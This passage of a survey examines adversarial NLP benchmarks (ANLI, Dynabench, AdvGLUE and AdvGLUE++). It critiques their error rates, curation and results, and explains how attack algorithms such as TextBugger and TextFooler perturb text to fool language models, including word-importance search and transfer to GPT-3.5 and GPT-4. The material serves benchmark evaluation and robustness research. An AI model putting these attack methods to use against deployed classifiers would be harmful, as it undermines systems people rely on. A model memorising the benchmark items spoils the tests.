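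Items where the model disagreed with the writer but the verifiers did not confirm the writer's label account for the difference between the two rates. In some of these, the writer had made a mistake and the model was right. Others were ambiguous and had no clearly correct label.

This gap shrank only from about 11 of every 100 hypotheses in round 1 to about 9 in rounds 2 and 3, while confirmed errors fell from 18 to between 8 and 9. By round 3, an apparent error was as likely to be a disputed item as a confirmed model error, so skipping the check would have doubled the reported error rate and left half the test set with doubtful labels. Checking matters more as models improve, because real model errors become rarer while people keep making mistakes at roughly the same rate.

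Nie and colleagues treat a falling error rate as a sign of better models, as long as the writers and passages stay comparable. In round 3 the passages were not comparable and the rate rose slightly, but on Wikipedia passages alone it kept falling, from 8.1% to 6.9%. The number of tries is harder to compare across rounds because the limit doubled after round 1.

### Why the adversaries score so low

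BERT-Large scored 0.0% on the test set from its own round. The RoBERTa models that replaced it scored 19.3% in round 2 and 20.4% in round 3, below the 33.3% expected from guessing.

BERT-Large had to score zero because the test set contains only items it had already got wrong, so the score doesn't measure its ability. In rounds 2 and 3, only the copy of RoBERTa that the software happened to pick had already got each item wrong. The other copies could have got it right but mostly did not, and Nie and colleagues conclude that the workers had found weaknesses the copies shared.

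Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to adversarial test sets in general on these grounds. Building a test from current models' failures guarantees that current models do poorly, they argue, and obscures the abilities that the test is supposed to measure. For the adversaries' own scores this is plainly right. Scores from models with no part in the collection mean more. XLNet, a 2019 model of a different design, trained on all the available data including ANLI and scored 67.6%, 50.7% and 48.3% on the three rounds. It therefore had real trouble with these items too, especially in the later rounds. (How to compare an adversary fairly with other models is a separate problem, and current models score far higher than any of these.)

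### What the items demand

To find out what makes the items hard, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, tagged all 3,200 development items by the kinds of inference they require. One linguist did the tagging, which took several hundred hours, and applied a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the right label. An item can have several tags, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

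| Type | What the reader needs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Outside facts, or a sense of what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numerical | Numbers, dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, "and" and "or", synonyms, idioms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Tricky | Word order, wordplay, what a phrase implies without stating it | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
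| Reference | Whom a name or pronoun refers to, family relationships | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

These items most commonly require outside knowledge, which is often trivial for people. In one item, a biker has hit a lamppost and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The label is entailment, but the model predicted neutral.

Another item depends on what people normally mean by "some". In the premise, Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing in a survey, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The label is contradiction, and both verifiers agreed. In formal logic, someone who gives all the information also gives some of it, so a model that applied that rule would get this item wrong.

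A few labels have also gone out of date. The passage in one item describes a 2004 remake of the 1978 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label is entailment, which was correct in 2019, but a model that uses today's date should reject the hypothesis.

A second linguist retagged 300 items as a check. The two agreed 72% of the time on the broad types and 91% on the detailed ones. Williams and colleagues compare both figures with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement is higher for rare tags, and many of the detailed tags are rare. Two people who each put a tag on a random 5% of items would agree about 90% of the time, mostly because both left it off. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to the broad mix of items, but differences of a few points mean little.

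The share of numerical items halved between rounds 1 and 3, and the change in text sources is enough to explain the fall. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and Williams and colleagues found numerical inference in 39.7% of Wikipedia items, 17.2% of news items and 3.5% of fiction items. Their totals imply that about 40% of round 3's Wikipedia items still needed it, the same as in round 1. The fall therefore need not mean that the adversaries had become better with numbers after training on round 1, or that workers had turned to other tactics in response.

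Williams and colleagues found that items depending on reference were the hardest for the models they compared, followed by the tricky and reasoning types, though the differences were modest. One of round 3's adversary models gave the correct label an average probability of 0.41 on reference items, 0.44 or 0.45 on the basic, tricky and reasoning types, and 0.52 on numerical ones. The researchers also call Wikipedia the easiest kind of text, since the same model gave the correct label 0.55 on Wikipedia items and at most 0.26 on other kinds. The comparison is unfair because 2,000 of the 2,200 Wikipedia items come from rounds 1 and 2. The model had trained on those rounds, whose writers had been trying to fool earlier models.

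### Does training on such items make models more robust?

Nie and colleagues claim that training on ANLI helps models, and that training on more rounds helps more. BERT-Large's scores on the later rounds are the clearest test of this, because it was an adversary only in round 1 and the later items were not selected for fooling it.

| BERT-Large's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
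| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Training on one round's data improved scores on later rounds only slightly. Training on round 1 raised the round 2 score by about four points and the round 3 score by half a point. Adding round 2 data raised the scores on rounds 1 and 2 by about 13 points each, but the round 3 score by only four. The round 3 score rose by a large amount only when round 3's own data was added.

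Training on ANLI helped even when the total amount of training data stayed the same. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training data with an equal amount of ANLI data, the model's accuracy on the round 2 development set rose from 26.1% to 42.9%, and its scores on SNLI and MNLI hardly changed.

Nie and colleagues also used a set of stress tests, built by other researchers, that each target one weakness. RoBERTa was the only model they tested both with and without ANLI training data. Adding that data raised its score on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and its score on antonyms by four or five points. They list negation and word overlap among the tests that benefited, but RoBERTa's scores on both changed by less than a point. Its score on misspelled text also barely changed, going from 86.2% to 86.3%.

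*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) made a comparison missing from these results, between adversarial and ordinary writing by similar people on the same passages. The study randomly assigned crowd workers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. All the groups saw the same Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions on each, with the answer to each question being a phrase in the passage. They earned the same base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for every question that fooled a model. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

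Kaushik and colleagues used questions from the BERT group and the group without a model to build three training sets of about 11,300 questions, with the same number of questions on each passage. The table gives RoBERTa's scores after training on each set, measured as the share of answers that match the reference answer exactly.

| Training questions | Adversarial test built against RoBERTa | DROP | SQuAD | NewsQA |
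|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled BERT | 21.9% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 33.8% |
| A random choice from the same writers | 21.3% | 38.1% | 65.4% | 39.5% |
| Written with no model involved | 12.8% | 24.4% | 66.4% | 44.0% |

Training on adversarial questions helped on the adversarial test and on DROP, whose writers had also worked against a model. On SQuAD and NewsQA, which are ordinary question-answering datasets, RoBERTa did better after training on ordinary questions. The pattern was stronger for BERT, which scored significantly higher on nine of 12 outside datasets after training on ordinary questions, and more than ten points higher on six of those nine.

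One reason may be that the bonus changed what people asked about. In samples of 100 questions each, 11 of the ones BERT got wrong needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the ordinary ones. Questions beginning with "who" or "when" became rarer, probably because BERT was good at them.

A random sample of the adversarial writers' questions also made better training data than the questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Mislabeled questions could also explain the result, because they tend to be more common among a model's failures and verifiers checked only about a fifth of the questions. In ANLI, where verifiers checked every apparent error, Nie and colleagues found that confirmed errors were much more useful for training than the same number of unverified items.

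Kaushik and colleagues collected only one round of data, and the advantage of adversarial data might take more rounds to appear. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* by collecting 20 rounds of NLI data. To make that affordable, they used only ten passages and two labels, entailed or not. One group of workers wrote without a model, a second wrote against a fixed RoBERTa, and a third wrote against a RoBERTa that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group produced 11,000 hypotheses. NLI researchers wrote the final test of about 1,000 items on the same passages with no model involved, so it did not favor any group.

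Ordinary data was better for the first four rounds, which agrees with Kaushik and colleagues' result. After that, the gains from ordinary data leveled off while those from adversarial data continued. After 20 rounds, the model trained against the updated adversary reached 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which therefore scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial hypotheses were longer and more varied, and fewer of them revealed the label without the premise.

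The adversarial data also helped ALBERT, a pretrained model that was not used to collect it. The gain was smaller, with ALBERT scoring 85.8% with data from the updated adversary and 83.1% with ordinary data. Each adversarial item cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial items are still better value because a few of them improve a model more than many ordinary ones.

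The gains were limited to the ten passages. On MNLI and on HANS, a test of whether NLI models rely on word overlap, the models from all three groups scored about the same as the model they started from. Each passage had about 700 training items, so the experiment shows that persistent adversarial writing covers a small subject more thoroughly than ordinary writing, but it provides no evidence of wider robustness.

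Enough adversarial data seems to prepare a model for later attacks of the same kind. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained a text generator on ANLI's round 1 and had it produce imitations. For example, it combined a hypothesis about the population of Nassau County with another about the Crystal Mountain Resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016." Adding the imitations to BERT-Large's training data raised the model's accuracy from 32.5% to 43.4% on round 2 and from 29.4% to 40.2% on round 3. Synthetic attacks that were not learned from the human examples, such as swapping words for synonyms, made the model worse on these tests.

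But nobody tried to write items that the improved model would get wrong. The later rounds were a fixed set of items that people had written against other models, and anyone who did try might have found new weaknesses.

The evidence favors training a system on a mix of adversarial and ordinary items. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, training on adversarial questions alone led to worse results on outside tests, and adding those questions to an existing ordinary dataset removed only part of the disadvantage. A system that improves on adversarial items also needs testing on ordinary ones, since the two scores can move in opposite directions.

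### Dynabench and the attempt to keep going

If the benefit takes many rounds to appear, the rounds have to continue. Facebook's AI laboratory, now Meta AI, launched a website called Dynabench in September 2020 to run them. Visitors or paid workers try to write items that a current model gets wrong, other people check the results, and the organizers release the data and start a new round when models have caught up. The site began with NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection.

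In *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), Meta AI proposed judging models by how often people can fool them, and said that the process "cannot saturate". That claim is too strong, because the rate would no longer distinguish between models if people almost never fooled them.

Cost will probably limit this kind of data collection first. Kiela and colleagues estimated that writing and checking an ANLI item cost about $1.00, compared with $0.64 for MNLI and $0.50 for SNLI, and they expected the cost to rise as models became harder to fool. They accepted the higher cost in the hope that each item would be more useful and the benchmarks would last longer.

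Kiela and colleagues also answered several objections. They accepted that scores from different rounds are not comparable, but pointed out that machine translation researchers already accept this of their yearly test sets. They recommended also testing on every past round and on good static test sets, because writers may target each new model's weakness while the model gets worse at handling old ones. They had no full answer to the objection that the data cannot account for future models, and suggested only that a varied group of adversaries would come closer to doing so.

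Hate speech detection produced the most encouraging early result. Trained analysts wrote the items over four rounds, and for about half the entries in the last three rounds they also made a minimally edited version with the opposite label. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and beat the models that HateCheck's builders had tried. The gain therefore extended beyond the adversarial data, but there was no comparison model trained on the same amount of ordinary data, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the adversarial writing.

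For NLI, Dynabench started a fourth round with two adversaries of different designs. By April 2021 it had 170,294 NLI items, only about 1,000 more than ANLI already had. Kiela and colleagues give a verified error rate of 33.2% for this collection, while Nie and colleagues give 9.5% for ANLI's three rounds, which make up more than 99% of it. The two groups must have counted differently, so a human success rate quoted for ANLI is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which figure it is.

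The platform as a whole grew faster. In 2021 VentureBeat quoted its developers as saying they had collected more than 400,000 examples. A year later *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) introduced software that let outsiders set up their own tasks by writing a short configuration file. Facebook then handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its hardware benchmarks. At that point the platform had over 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples.

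MLCommons later placed Dynabench under a research group on data quality, which planned to add three tasks a year. In late 2024, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML Research Working Group* page still listed finding a "sustainable funding model" as a goal. ANLI still consists of its original three rounds, so models today are scored on a fixed test set written to fool models from 2019.

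## Altering existing items with attack algorithms: AdvGLUE

People wrote every item in ANLI, whereas AdvGLUE relies mostly on attack algorithms. These algorithms can try far more variations than a crowd worker can, but they cannot reliably check whether an altered item's original label is still correct. Much of the work on AdvGLUE therefore went into discarding altered items.

Wang, Xu and colleagues took their source items from GLUE's development sets, using all of SST-2 and RTE and a sample of 1,000 items from each of the larger tasks. They combined the output of ten automatic methods with items from four human-written collections.

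### The kinds of change

| Kind of change | Method | Test items | Example | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | TextBugger | 933 | "matching programs" becomes "mathcing programs" | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Synonym swaps | TextFooler | 431 | Getting fat on the "chest" becomes getting fat on the "torso" | Different questions | Same question |
| Context-based substitutions | BERT-ATTACK | 324 | "far less funny than the original" becomes "far smaller funny" | Negative | Positive |
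| Substitutions from a knowledge base | SememePSO | 496 | People who "influenced" your life become people who "infected" it | Same question | Different questions |
| Combinations of these | CompAttack | 362 | "bubble" becomes "bybble" | Positive | Negative |
| Altered syntax | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 | Jobs "has never really let this idea go" becomes "had never" | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Distracting text | StressTest, CheckList | 1,013 | "and true is true" follows a hypothesis about unwelcome visitors | Entailment | Contradiction |
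| Human-written cases | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | 747 | A reviewer finds a film perfect but used to find it annoying | Positive | Negative |

TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, like TextBugger, start with the words that most affect the model's answer. A common way to find them is to delete each word in turn and measure how far the model's confidence in the right label falls. Suppose a model correctly labels a review as negative with 95% confidence. If deleting "foolish" lowers that to 60% and deleting "film" lowers it only to 94%, the attack starts with "foolish". It tries replacements for that word, keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and moves on to the next word until the prediction changes or there are no replacements left to try.

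The word-level algorithms differ mainly in where they get their replacements:

- TextBugger inserts a space, deletes a letter, swaps two letters, or replaces a letter with a neighboring key or a look-alike character. "Foolish" can become "fo01ish".
- TextFooler considers 50 words whose embeddings are close to the original's. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents how a word is used, so close neighbors are often synonyms, but not always.
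- BERT-ATTACK hides the word and takes BERT's 48 best guesses at what belongs in the gap. A guess can fit the sentence and still mean the opposite of the original, so AdvGLUE's builders also screened out antonyms.
- SememePSO uses HowNet, a knowledge base that breaks word meanings into smaller units, and searches for the best combination of swaps.
- CompAttack draws on typos, a knowledge base and context together, and needs access to the model's internal values.

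CompAttack looks for the change that minimizes

‖e\*‖ₚ + c · g(x′).

Here e\* is the change to the text's numerical representation and ‖e\*‖ₚ is its size. The term g(x′) is the attack objective, which falls as the altered text x′ comes closer to fooling the model. The constant c sets the weight of this objective relative to the size of the change. The algorithm therefore tries to fool the model while changing as few words as possible.

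The syntactic attacks rewrite more of the sentence. SCPN is a neural network trained to paraphrase a sentence into a given grammatical structure, and AdvGLUE uses its ten most common structures. T3 adjusts a numerical representation of the whole sentence and generates new text from it. AdvFever applies 23 hand-written rules that should preserve meaning but often produce strange English. In one case, it turned a reviewer's bet that the video game was more fun than the film into a sentence about a film named "i 'll bet the video game".

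Adding distracting text requires no search. StressTest appends one of three obviously true statements to the hypothesis, and CheckList adds a random web address or user name. AdvGLUE excludes QQP from this category because adding text to one question could change whether the two questions mean the same thing.

The human-written cases have no unaltered version. CheckList's templates cover negation and the order of events, and StressTest's cover reasoning with numbers. The ANLI items come directly from ANLI. The AdvSQuAD items pair a question with a sentence that resembles an answer, such as a question about the day of the Super Bowl and a sentence giving the date of the "Champ Bowl".

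### Which altered items survived

Wang, Xu and colleagues put the output of the word-level and syntactic attacks through four steps:

1. Generate altered items against each of the three adversary models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models, all trained on GLUE.
2. Discard an item unless it transfers, meaning that the other two adversary models get it wrong as well.
3. Discard word-level items in which more than 15% of the words changed. For syntactic attacks, keep the items closest to the original according to BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.
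4. Show each remaining item to five crowd workers. Keep it only if at least four choose the same label and that label is the original one.

The 15% limit allows three changes in a 20-word sentence but none in a six-word sentence, where a single change is 17%. Texts this short therefore can't appear among the word-level items.

To qualify, the crowd workers first had to answer at least 17 of 20 ordinary GLUE items correctly. A hundred people took the test for each task, and the number who passed ranged from 33 for MNLI to 70 for SST-2.

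Wang, Xu and colleagues did not apply this curation, including the five-person vote, to the distracting text or the human-written cases, which they considered valid by definition or already checked by the people who made them. These make up 1,760 of the 4,978 test items, or more than a third.

The vote didn't catch every flawed example either. One printed example began as two questions asking whether someone can learn MMA (mixed martial arts), one at age 26 and the other at 24. A syntactic attack rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions now concern the age of 24, but the label is still "not equivalent", so a model that calls them equivalent is marked wrong. Replacing "influenced" with "infected" is also doubtful, since infecting someone's life doesn't clearly mean influencing it.

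AdvGLUE's hidden test set is based on 90% of the source items, and the rest form a public development set. Developers submit their model to a website, which runs it on the hidden items.

### Measuring an attack

AdvGLUE's builders used three related measures to compare the algorithms. All of them count only items that the model answered correctly before alteration.

- **Attack success rate** is the share of those items that the model gets wrong afterwards.
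- **Curated attack success rate** is the share that the model gets wrong afterwards and that also survive curation.
- **Filter rate** is 1 − (curated attack success rate ÷ attack success rate), the share of apparent successes that curation removes.

On SST-2, for example, TextFooler's attack success rate was 95.38%, averaged over the three adversary models, but its curated rate was only 8.97%. The filter rate is therefore 1 − 8.97/95.38, or about 90.6% (the published figure is 90.62%).

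For every 1,000 reviews that the adversary models had classified correctly, TextFooler changed the answer on about 954. The builders' breakdown of the rejections, converted to the same scale, looks like this:

| What happened | Share of apparent successes | Out of 954 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three adversary models | 63.56% | 606 |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 11.06% | 105 |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 10.56% | 101 |
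| Annotators agreed on a different label | 5.43% | 52 |
| Survived | 9.4% | 90 |

### Were 90% of the attacks invalid?

AdvGLUE's best-known finding is that around 90% of the examples from most attack algorithms either change the original meaning or mislead human annotators as well. Later papers repeat it. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), for example, uses it to justify having people check a Tibetan benchmark, and proposes keeping an altered text only if every annotator rates its similarity to the original as at least 4 out of 5.

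The breakdown doesn't support the claim as worded. In the TextFooler example, annotators rejected 153 of the 954 apparent successes, or 16%. Another 606 were removed because they fooled one adversary model but not all three, which doesn't show whether the text makes sense. A typo that fools BERT but not RoBERTa is still a valid attack on BERT. The pattern is the same on all five tasks, where annotators rejected an average of 10% to 14% of the word-level attacks' apparent successes.

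But annotators saw only the items that had passed the automatic steps. In the TextFooler example, they rejected 63% of about 243 items. Across the five tasks, they rejected between 53% and 71%. These rejection rates are a better basis for judging quality, and they are still a poor result for the algorithms.

Even this share may not hold for attacks in general. If a swapped word changes a review from positive to negative, all three models will probably predict "negative", which counts as three errors. The transfer requirement therefore favors items whose correct label has changed. The 15% limit has the opposite effect because it removes the most heavily altered text.

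Other checks also found many invalid attacks, though fewer than 90%:

- Wang, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the share of valid alterations was as low as 65.5%.
- *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) had people check a small sample of altered financial sentences. The paper's own attack preserved the label 59% of the time and the strongest competing attack 50%. The paper warns that such rates vary widely because researchers share no standard settings for measuring them.
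- In *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (2024), three annotators judged good responses that TextFooler had altered, and labeled 65% of them bad. They were judging the quality of the writing, so clumsy wording alone could have cost a response its label.

*TaeBench* (2024) cites two more studies in which word-substitution attacks produced a large share of ungrammatical replacements. Roughly a third to two-thirds of raw attacks seem to keep their label, depending on the algorithm and the task, so a raw attack success rate can't be read as a model's error rate on valid text.

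Typos work much better than synonyms as attacks. On SST-2, annotators rejected about 3% of the apparent successes of TextBugger, which introduces typos, compared with 16% for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Readers can easily understand a misspelled word, but a near-synonym can change the meaning of a sentence. TextBugger had the highest curated success rate on three of the five tasks and came close to the highest on the other two, which is why typos are the largest word-level category in AdvGLUE.

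Curation also raised annotator agreement. For TextFooler on SST-2, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Task averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.38 before curation and from 0.44 to 0.67 after it. Some increase was inevitable, because curation removed the items on which people disagreed.

Wang, Xu and colleagues report human accuracy between 85% and 92%, depending on the task, but these figures have the same weakness. They compared one randomly chosen annotator with the majority vote, and they kept an item only if at least four of the five annotators agreed. A random annotator should therefore match the majority at least 80% of the time, while a new group of readers might do worse.

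### The results in 2021

Wang, Xu and colleagues trained ten models on ordinary GLUE data and tested them on both benchmarks. The table gives averages over the five tasks. (The two averages cover different items, so the gap is only a rough measure of the damage.)

| | GLUE | AdvGLUE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 85.76 | 33.68 | 52.08 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 93.16 | 41.69 | 51.47 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 91.44 | 50.21 | 41.23 |
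| T5-Large | 90.39 | 56.82 | 33.57 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 91.87 | 59.22 | 32.65 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 92.67 | 60.86 | 31.81 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 | 55.41 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 | 38.91 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 | 41.81 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 | 43.02 |

BERT scored below chance on every task. The model tested was a newly trained copy rather than the adversary model, but its low scores, like the adversaries' scores on ANLI, are largely a result of selection.

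Bowman and Dahl's objection to adversarial test sets applies here too, since a model could rise in the ranking just by making different errors from the models used to select the examples. Wang, Xu and colleagues reply that the transfer requirement selects weaknesses that many models share. As evidence, they note that ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa, even though only RoBERTa was used in the selection.

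However, ELECTRA's low average comes from only two tasks. It scored 23% on RTE, where guessing gives 50%, and between 15% and 20% on the two halves of MNLI, where guessing gives 33%. On the other three tasks it did as well as RoBERTa or better. Wang, Xu and colleagues do not explain why ELECTRA was so consistently wrong on two tasks and not on the rest. The scores of T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa, all well above RoBERTa's, fit Bowman and Dahl's concern better than ELECTRA's do.

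#### Weak points by category

| | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 32.0% | 57.2% | 74.9% |
| Synonym swaps | 42.0% | 56.5% | 65.1% |
| Context-based substitutions | 45.2% | 60.5% | 68.0% |
| Substitutions from a knowledge base | 45.9% | 49.8% | 65.3% |
| Combinations | 33.9% | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| Altered syntax | 44.9% | 50.5% | 57.4% |
| Distracting text | 24.2% | 41.9% | 47.2% |
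| CheckList (human-written) | 16.3% | 37.8% | 45.1% |
| StressTest (human-written) | 23.2% | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| ANLI | 13.5% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| AdvSQuAD | 10.5% | 35.1% | 54.4% |

Models did worst on the human-written cases, and distracting text hurt them more than altered syntax. Wang, Xu and colleagues also list typos among the most effective word-level attacks, but typos were the most damaging word-level change for BERT and the least damaging for DeBERTa.

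The categories are hard to compare because they cover different tasks and their items were selected in different ways. The ANLI items, for example, were chosen because BERT or RoBERTa got them wrong. Every AdvSQuAD item has the label "not answered", so a program that always gave that answer would score 100%. The 57 AdvSQuAD items are also too few for a precise estimate.

#### Training methods that were meant to help

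The papers introducing the training methods SMART, FreeLB and InfoBERT had reported gains in robustness. FreeLB, for example, makes small harmful changes to the numerical representation of the training text and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. On AdvGLUE, SMART raised RoBERTa's average score by 3.5 points and FreeLB raised it by 0.3, while InfoBERT lowered it by 4.2. But SMART lowered BERT's average by 3.4 points.

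Even SMART's gain depends on one small task. RoBERTa's score rose by 25 points on RTE, which has only 304 test items, and fell by nearly eight on SST-2, which has 1,420. Each task counts equally in the average, so RTE alone added five points, and the other four tasks together offset part of that. Replacing RoBERTa with DeBERTa raised the average by more than ten points, three times as much as the best of these training methods.

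### AdvGLUE++ and newer models

AdvGLUE's attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa, which choose a label from a fixed list. By 2023 most interest had moved to models that answer a prompt by generating text. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined eight aspects of the trustworthiness of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including toxicity, privacy and robustness to attack. It tested robustness to attack with AdvGLUE and a new extension, AdvGLUE++.

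The researchers attacked three open models derived from Meta's LLaMA: Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. They used TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO and SemAttack, which searches for replacements in the model's numerical representations. To adapt the attacks to text generators, they based each one on the probability that the model would produce each possible answer after the prompt. They then gave the altered items to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment tests transfer rather than direct attacks on the GPT models.

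| | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary models | BERT, RoBERTa, a RoBERTa ensemble | Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B, StableVicuna-13B |
| Kinds of change | Word-level, sentence-level, human-written | Word-level only |
| Items | 4,978 (test set) | 42,017 |
| Transfer requirement | All three adversaries, for curated items | None described |
| Human vote | Four of five annotators, for curated items | None described |

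AdvGLUE++ is more than eight times as large as AdvGLUE, but the description of its construction includes no equivalent of the curation that removed about nine in ten of AdvGLUE's apparently successful attacks. The attack algorithms have built-in rules meant to preserve meaning, but AdvGLUE's curation had shown that these rules are not enough.

#### What the GPT models scored

With a basic prompt and no worked examples, the March 2023 versions of the two models had these average accuracies:

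| Test items | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 78.2% | 67.4% |
| AdvGLUE++, written against Alpaca | 55.6% | 49.2% |
| AdvGLUE++, written against Vicuna | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| AdvGLUE++, written against StableVicuna | 63.3% | 59.7% |

GPT-4 scored well above the best model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard at the time, which had 65.8%, and GPT-3.5 scored about the same as that model. Both GPT models scored much lower on AdvGLUE++. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models remain vulnerable to strong attacks, despite their good results on AdvGLUE.

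Wrong labels could also explain the lower scores, because the two sets differ in quality control as well as in the attacks' targets. The results on QQP's question pairs suggest that wrong labels account for part of the difference. GPT-4 scored 92.2% on AdvGLUE's QQP items but 23.1% on the AdvGLUE++ items derived from Alpaca, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing one word in a question can easily change its meaning, and AdvGLUE's annotators rejected about two-thirds of the word-level QQP items they reviewed.

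The results for the two GPT models also suggest that some of the AdvGLUE++ labels are wrong. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by ten points on AdvGLUE's QQP items, but GPT-3.5 did slightly better on the QQP items in all three AdvGLUE++ sets. If the labels were right, the more capable model would normally keep at least some of its lead. This isn't proof, since both models might share a weakness with Alpaca, but nobody should treat the 23.1% as an error rate until people have checked a sample of the items.

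Some of the most striking figures also rest on very few items. *DecodingTrust* highlights a 100% success rate for BERT-ATTACK against GPT-3.5, on MNLI items written against Vicuna. Other results in the same row include 76.92% and 81.82%, which match 10 items out of 13 and 9 out of 11, so the 100% probably comes from a similarly small group.

Wang, Chen and colleagues report that attacks on Alpaca transfer best, but this result depends on how the error rates are averaged. When each attack algorithm counts equally, the items written against Vicuna are harder for both GPT models. GPT-4's average error rate is then 46.8% on the Vicuna items and 40.5% on the Alpaca items.

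#### Warning the model about the attack

*DecodingTrust* also tested a prompt that warned the model that an adversary might add typos, grammar errors or synonyms and asked it to ignore them. With this warning, GPT-4's accuracy on AdvGLUE hardly changed (from 78.2% to 78.4%), and GPT-3.5's fell from 67.4% to 64.1%.

Unlike the older models, GPT-3.5 often failed by giving an answer that the prompt had not offered, such as saying that the sentence was jumbled or lacked context. It did this on 2.1% of the adversarial items with the basic prompt and on 9.8% with the warning, an increase large enough to account for the whole fall in accuracy. The benchmark counts these replies as errors, although in a product it may be better to point out that a message is garbled than to guess its meaning.

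#### Three numbers for one result

*DecodingTrust* defines "attack success rate" differently, as 1 minus the accuracy on altered items, so it includes items that the model would have got wrong without the alteration. Other studies report the drop in accuracy between the original and altered items.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 original items correctly. After the items are altered, it still answers 60 of those 80 correctly, and it gets the 20 it originally missed wrong again. The attack success rate is 20/80, or 25%, under AdvGLUE's definition and 40/100, or 40%, under *DecodingTrust*'s. Accuracy drops by 20 points. All three figures correctly describe the same result, so success rates from the two papers can't be compared directly.

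### How researchers use the two sets now

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ among the standard tests of how well language understanding holds up under common attacks. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform that tests the safety and security of language models, includes 576 AdvGLUE prompts in its robustness score. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), the four main benchmarks that contain adversarial misspellings, including AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, all use TextBugger to generate them. Agreement between those benchmarks on typos is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

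*Generalizing Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ for training as well as testing. It studies whether a strong model can learn robustness from a weaker one, and splits each task's items into 40% for training, 40% held out and 20% for testing. AdvGLUE++ contains many versions of the same source text. For QNLI, 1,000 source items produced 14,987 altered ones, or about 15 each. Unless all versions of a text stay in the same part of the split, a model can train on near-copies of test items. Even then, the test covers only the five attacks that the model trained on.

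*Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) used AdvGLUE++ to study how training and compression affect robustness. It measured the drop in accuracy from GLUE items to altered ones on three tasks. The table compares two sizes of LLaMA-2, each in a base form that only continues text and a chat form further trained to follow instructions.

| Drop in accuracy, in points | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
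|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 0.1 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Chat, 7 billion parameters | 22.1 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| Base, 13 billion parameters | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| Chat, 13 billion parameters | 41.6 | 32.6 | 31.4 |

Asante and colleagues conclude that chat models are generally more vulnerable, and that larger models are not necessarily more robust. They attribute the vulnerability of chat models to instruction-following, which they think leads these models to comply with attacks. This explanation doesn't fit AdvGLUE++, whose attacks misspell or replace words and contain no instructions.

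A simpler explanation is that a model with low accuracy on the original items can't drop much further. A model that guessed on both versions would show a drop of about zero and look perfectly robust. The smallest base model's drop of 0.1 points on SST-2 could mean that the attacks had no effect, or that the model was already doing badly on the original items.

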